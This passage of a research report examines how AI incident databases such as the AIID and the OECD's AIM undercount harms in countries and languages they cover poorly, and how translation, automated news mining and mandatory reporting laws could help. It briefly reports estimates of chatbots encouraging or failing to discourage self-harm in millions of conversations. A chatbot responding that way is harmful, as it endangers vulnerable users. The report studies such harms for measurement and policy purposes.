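Dividing recorded incidents by AI news events does not correct for the mix of countries, because both numbers are still world totals. In the invented example, suppose that AI news grew from 22,000 events to 26,000 while recorded incidents grew from 220 to 260. The share would be 1% in both years whether harms rose by 55% and country B stayed badly covered, or harms stayed flat and coverage of B improved.

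The share of AI news stories that are about harm can also fall while harm rises, if stories about AI investment, products and elections grow faster than those about harm. The volume of AI news is a poor proxy for how much people are exposed to AI.

The share is also small enough that minor changes in AIM's software could affect it. According to the OECD's methodology, AIM analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and keeps about 10, or about 30 by another figure it gives. If the models wrongly accepted one in a hundred irrelevant events, they would add about 10 false entries a day, enough to double the lower figure. A slightly stricter or looser model could therefore shift the share more than a real change in harm would.

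Dividing each country's incidents by that country's own AI news would be better, because it would correct for sudden increases in AI coverage that happen in one country and not in another. The OECD would need to assign a country to all the AI news that contains no incident, but its methodology describes country labels only for events that enter AIM. The world figure would also still need a weight for each country, which can't be derived from incident counts.

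Abraham and colleagues attempt a fuller correction, using methods from infectious disease surveillance. They adjust for reporting delay, divide by a measure of exposure, and then statistically remove the effect of media attention. For deepfakes, they measure attention by the worldwide Google Trends index for the search term, and exposure by the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to eight popular deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. Both measures are global, so this correction also does not adjust for the mix of countries. They found their models and similar ones inadequate for determining risk, and recommend that expert panels use the results as one input to their judgement.

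### Shares of 14 themes

The OECD's February 2026 paper on trends tracks the share of AIM's coverage that goes to each of 14 themes, including privacy and synthetic media, rather than total growth. It finds that some themes gain share, some lose it and some come and go.

Shares add up to 100%, so a surge in one theme lowers the shares of the others. A falling share for privacy could mean fewer privacy harms, or the same number alongside many more deepfakes. The OECD therefore describes its findings as shifts in attention and relative coverage.

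The mix of countries also affects these shares. Allaham and colleagues, for example, found malicious use in 31% of American articles and 38% of British ones. If American articles fell from half of a collection to a quarter, and the rest resembled the British ones, the share for malicious use would rise from about 34.5% to about 36.3% with no change in either country. This shift is small, so a large swing in a theme would need another explanation, unless newspapers in other languages differ from American ones much more than British newspapers do.

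What editors search for can have a much larger effect. Atherton filed 25 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 under political and civic influence operations, and 14 of those 25 come from the search of Kosovo's news. The category makes up 17% of the batch but would make up only 8% without the Kosovo incidents, so one editor's interest in a small country roughly doubled its apparent share.

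This is a reason to be cautious about other trends by category. Booth reports that AIID incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, while those involving misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The eightfold rise is too large to blame on a few searches, but a modest fall in one year could easily come from what people submitted. MIT, whose tracker sorts AIID incidents by type of risk, asks users to treat the tracker's trends as indicative and to check them against other evidence.

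### Lower bounds and single-country trends

Incident counts remain useful as lower bounds because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the true amount of harm can't be smaller than the amount recorded, however patchy the coverage. This holds only for a cleaned count, without hazards, unproven allegations or repeated entries. On 4 December 2026, for example, AIM listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice under the United States. It classified both entries as hazards because investors only feared what AI might do to encryption.

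Two lower bounds can't show whether the number of incidents rose or fell. "At least 233 in 2024" and "at least 362 in 2025" would both be true even if the real number had fallen from 20,000 to 10,000.

The other use that remains valid is tracking trends within one country under a fixed method. This removes the problem of unequal weights between countries, though press attention can still change over time. Mengesha and colleagues limited their case study of chatbots and self-harm to users in the United States. They asked how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

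They estimate that Americans had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded harmfully in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while their share fell from 60% to about a third. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, exposure rose while harm per conversation fell in 59% of runs, and both rose in 10%. The trend was too flat to classify in the remaining 32%.

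The researchers derived these numbers mainly from OpenAI's published figures on its users and its models' responses, which they extended to all chatbots. They also assumed that Americans made up 18% of ChatGPT users throughout the period. If that share fell as ChatGPT spread abroad, they overestimated the growth in both conversations and harm.

The incident databases showed much faster growth over the same two years. Matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AIID and from eight to 77 in AIM. With duplicates, safety tests and general articles removed, individual cases rose from two to six in the AIID and from one to three in AIM. Even these cleaned counts tripled, while the estimated harm grew by a factor of 1.7. The comparison is loose because the databases mostly record deaths and injuries, while the estimate counts conversations. There are also too few cases to establish a growth rate.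 AIM changed its method near the end of 2024, so its two years don't meet the condition of a fixed protocol either.

Data are better where the law mandates reporting. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions, and it publishes the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues used these records as a benchmark for the AIID's driverless-car incidents, because collisions per mile in one state don't depend on what newspapers choose to cover.

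Narrowing the question also leaves fewer incidents to count. The AIID's driverless-car series has 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of those months had none. If a country has 20 recorded incidents a year, that number could easily change by four or five through chance alone, so a 25% rise would be little evidence of a real increase. As of May 2024, AIAAIC had recorded only 21 incidents in total for India. For now, the countries with enough incidents to support their own trend lines are mostly those the databases already cover best.

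## Efforts to collect incidents from more countries and languages

Trend lines for India and other thinly covered countries will be usable only if the databases record more incidents from those countries. The AIID has been trying to widen its coverage since August 2022, when it began accepting reports in languages other than English. McGregor and Varela (2022) acknowledged in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that every report in the database had been in English until then.

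### Translation and search at the AIID

Contributors can now submit an article in any of 133 languages. The AIID tags the report with its source language and machine-translates it into each language the site supports. At launch, the site supported only English and Spanish. McGregor and Varela explained that translating the site's menus and forms takes time, that they had many collaborators who could correct errors in those two languages, and that they did not trust machine translation in the languages it handled worst. They planned to add French within a month, and the site now has a French version, which includes a translation of the announcement titled *Rapport d'incident multilingue*.

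Translation happens after someone submits an article, so it helps editors and readers understand foreign reports but does not help anyone find them. A Thai speaker can submit a Thai article, but must first hear of the database and then fill in a form in another language.

Translation quality was a concern in 2022. In tests between Spanish and English, McGregor and Varela found the results understandable but awkward and inconsistent. They also describe Google Lens translating the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister as an obscene insult. An editor who can't read the original has to rely on the translation to decide whether an AI system caused the harm, so a bad translation could lead the editor to reject a valid case. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and finding the article is probably the bigger obstacle now.

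There is no published count that would show whether the change worked. The summary pages of the AI Incident Database rank reports by source domain, author and submitter, but not by language. A count by language should be easy to produce, since every report has a language tag and the data is available for download. The indirect evidence suggests a small effect, because Richards and colleagues noted a heavy reliance on English-language media in data from March 2025, more than two and a half years after the launch.

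In the October 2026 editorial guide, Atherton and McGregor warn editors about "availability bias", which leads them to overrepresent incidents that are in English, highly publicised or easy to search for. They advise editors to search local outlets, regulators, technical notices and non-English terms "when feasible". They also recommend local reporting as a check on cultural bias, such as judging every case by one country's assumptions about privacy or labour.

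This rule is too recent to have measurable results, and "when feasible" lets each editor decide how much to search. The guide sets no priority languages and contains no instruction to log searches. A researcher who finds no incidents from Laos therefore can't tell whether an editor searched in Lao and found nothing, or never searched.

Atherton's search of Kosovo's local news added 15 incidents before the rule, and is better evidence that searching works. Doing the same for every poorly covered country would be a lot of work for a small team, and each new language makes duplicates harder to avoid. Editors already have to check for translated names and alternative spellings before creating a record.

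### A collection built from Chinese news

Software can search far more articles than editors can. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that a team in Beijing built from Chinese and English news and the existing contents of the AIID and AIAAIC. The software first searched the large news archives for articles containing any of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then kept those that described a risk from AI and separated reports of specific events from general discussion. To count as a report of a specific event, an article had to identify who was involved, the kind of incident, the AI system involved, and either the time or the place.

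| Source | Language | Articles about AI | Articles about AI risk | Reports of specific events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl News, 2022–2025 | English | 2,300,000 | 390,000 | 80,200 |
| China News, October 2023–2025 | Chinese | 2,980,000 | 369,000 | 177,000 |
| OpenNewsArchive, 2023 | Chinese | 65,600 | 7,900 | 1,400 |
| AIID and AIAAIC | Mixed | – | 8,600 | 6,100 |

About two thirds of the event reports come from the two Chinese news sources. By comparison, AIAAIC had labelled only 53 incidents "China" by May 2024. The Chinese-language press evidently contains much material that the English-language databases have not used.

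The table can't show whether AI does more harm in China than elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues bought the China News articles from a commercial supplier that had already selected negative stories about AI, whereas Common Crawl is a general archive of news. Chinese newspapers also report on American chatbots and cars. The software extracts the country of each event, but the team publishes distributions only for causes, risk levels and types of risk.

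Grouping articles about the same event reduced the 264,776 reports to 54,386 incidents, which is probably too many. In a test on 351 known incidents, the software produced 476 groups, 36% too many. If it split the whole collection to the same degree, the true figure would be about 40,000, still nearly three times the number of incidents and hazards in AIM in mid-2026. RiskNet's scope is different, however, and its largest category, at about 20%, is AI that lacks capability or robustness. The team trained and tested the grouping software on reports from the AIID and AIAAIC, which are mostly in English, so its accuracy on Chinese articles is uncertain.

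The same method could work for other languages with large digital news archives. It would be harder in a country where few newspapers are online or no company sells a feed of their articles. Such projects also need money for upkeep. An earlier project, *Where in the World is AI?*, was an interactive map of harmful and helpful uses of AI. When Agarwal and Nene looked at it for their study of incident databases, it had not been updated since 2021 and its data was inaccessible.

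### Missing records and missed records

Iradukunda disagrees with Agarwal and Nene about the main cause of the imbalance. Iradukunda's structural explanation is that a database built on public reports can't include harms that never become public. Iradukunda proposes funding the people best placed to notice such harms, including local researchers, journalists and civil society groups, and having African governments set up national monitoring. One of Iradukunda's examples is a July 2026 report on how the terrorist group Boko Haram used chatbots to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. An ordinary news search probably wouldn't have found this before someone investigated it.

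Agarwal and Nene put more of the blame on how reporting works. They point out that nobody has an incentive to report and most governments, companies and members of the public don't know the databases exist. They want the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, to lead work on common reporting standards that prioritize including developing countries. They also recommend awareness campaigns, as well as standards that would let AI applications report their own incidents automatically.

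Both causes matter, and fixing only one would still leave many harms out of the database. Suppose a country has 100 harms, local journalists and courts document 10 of them, and a database finds one of the 10. Perfect search and translation would raise the number of entries from one to 10, but the other 90 harms would still be missing because nobody documented them. If local monitors instead doubled the number of documented harms to 20 and the database still found one in 10, it would have two entries. With both improvements, it would have 20.

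The Kosovo search suggests that Iradukunda's explanation is incomplete. Those 15 cases were already in the local press, and the AIID lacked them because nobody had looked. Iradukunda's statement that the gap is "not a failure of the databases" appeared on the AIID's own blog, with comments from Atherton and McGregor on the draft, so it is not an independent assessment. The explanation is stronger for harms that are hard to see, such as those caused by a biased welfare or credit system, because searching more newspapers would seldom reveal them.

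The standard form that Agarwal and Nene propose does not give anyone a reason to fill it in. The ITU has some experience with incident reporting, since its resolutions encourage countries to set up national computer incident response teams and share information across borders. But Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that these efforts mainly concern cybersecurity.

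In that later paper they propose something closer to the local monitoring that Iradukunda wants. India has no general AI law, so they suggest adding AI incidents to its existing telecommunications rules. Operators would have to report high-risk failures, and an existing government body would collect the data. One example is an AI spam filter that blocks legitimate messages, a failure that operators have commercial reasons not to disclose. India has over a billion telecom subscribers, so even a rule for one industry could produce many records, but the public databases would benefit only if the government released those records.

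### Submissions and court rulings for AIM

The OECD plans to add sources other than news to AIM. As of December 2026, it was still developing an open submission process, and it listed court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities as "next steps". AIM does not yet include incidents from any of these sources.

Submissions could add reports of harms that no newspaper covered and let victims describe what happened to them. At present, other people usually describe it for them. For example, none of the records for the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account. The OECD says it wants submissions from "stakeholders from diverse backgrounds".

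The AIID and AIAAIC have long accepted submissions from anyone, but this does not ensure that people everywhere contribute, and most of the AIID's submissions still come from a small group. The AIID has a leaderboard to encourage contributors, but it ranks them by how much they submit, so an English-language article about a well-known company counts as much as a case from a country with no entries.

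AIM's form may also be demanding, because it will follow the 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), these include how autonomous the system was and whether several AI systems interacted, and reporters can also describe failures in the data or the model. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm is unlikely to know any of this. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report voluntarily. A short form in many languages, with staff to fill in the technical details later, would probably attract reports from a wider range of people.

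The OECD plans to add court rulings and supervisory decisions to AIM "wherever they exist". Rulings could reveal cases that the press ignored, and a ruling in Portuguese or Korean is as official as one in English. But they would have a different bias, because they exist only where victims can afford to sue, and AIM can use them only where courts publish them.

### Mandatory reporting

Legal reporting duties are the most direct way to record harms that companies would otherwise keep private. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

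The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, the reporting deadline is between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. This is much faster than cases usually reach the AIID through the press, but the definition leaves out near misses and many lesser harms. Agarwal and Nene point out that it would miss a biased network system that gives some customers worse service, because the disruption is not irreversible.

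The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, this postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The duty to report covers the same systems, so regular reporting will probably not start before those dates.

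Reporting on general-purpose models has begun, but it is unclear which incidents must be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the EU AI Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act did cover an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents. If companies interpret the duty differently, even a complete count of the reports would be inconsistent.

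Researchers may never see such a count, because the authorities don't have to publish the reports. When Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the law in May 2026, no rule required the EU authorities to combine them either. The Digital Omnibus partly combines them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it puts the AI Office in charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office will also receive serious incident reports, which should make them easier to count but does not make them public.

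The American laws are narrower. California requires a few developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report "critical safety incidents", such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will apply the same definition from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

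While the reports stay confidential, they won't directly change the public databases, but regulators in Europe and California will learn about harms that regulators elsewhere do not. If authorities publish them, the imbalance between rich and poor countries could grow. Suppose the databases capture 10% of harms in Poland and 1% in Kenya. If published reports raised the Polish rate to 40%, it would go from 10 times Kenya's rate to 40 times, with no change in harm in either country. Kenya would gain little from the EU's rules for high-risk systems, because the Act directs providers to report to the member state where an incident occurred, and the same product could fail in Nairobi without anyone having to report it.

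Publication could still reduce the bias towards English, since most EU countries use other languages. It would bring Poland's capture rate closer to that of the United States but widen the gap between Poland and Kenya. The databases would need to label incidents from mandatory reports so that researchers could count them separately. Otherwise, the new legal duty to report could look like a sudden rise in harm.
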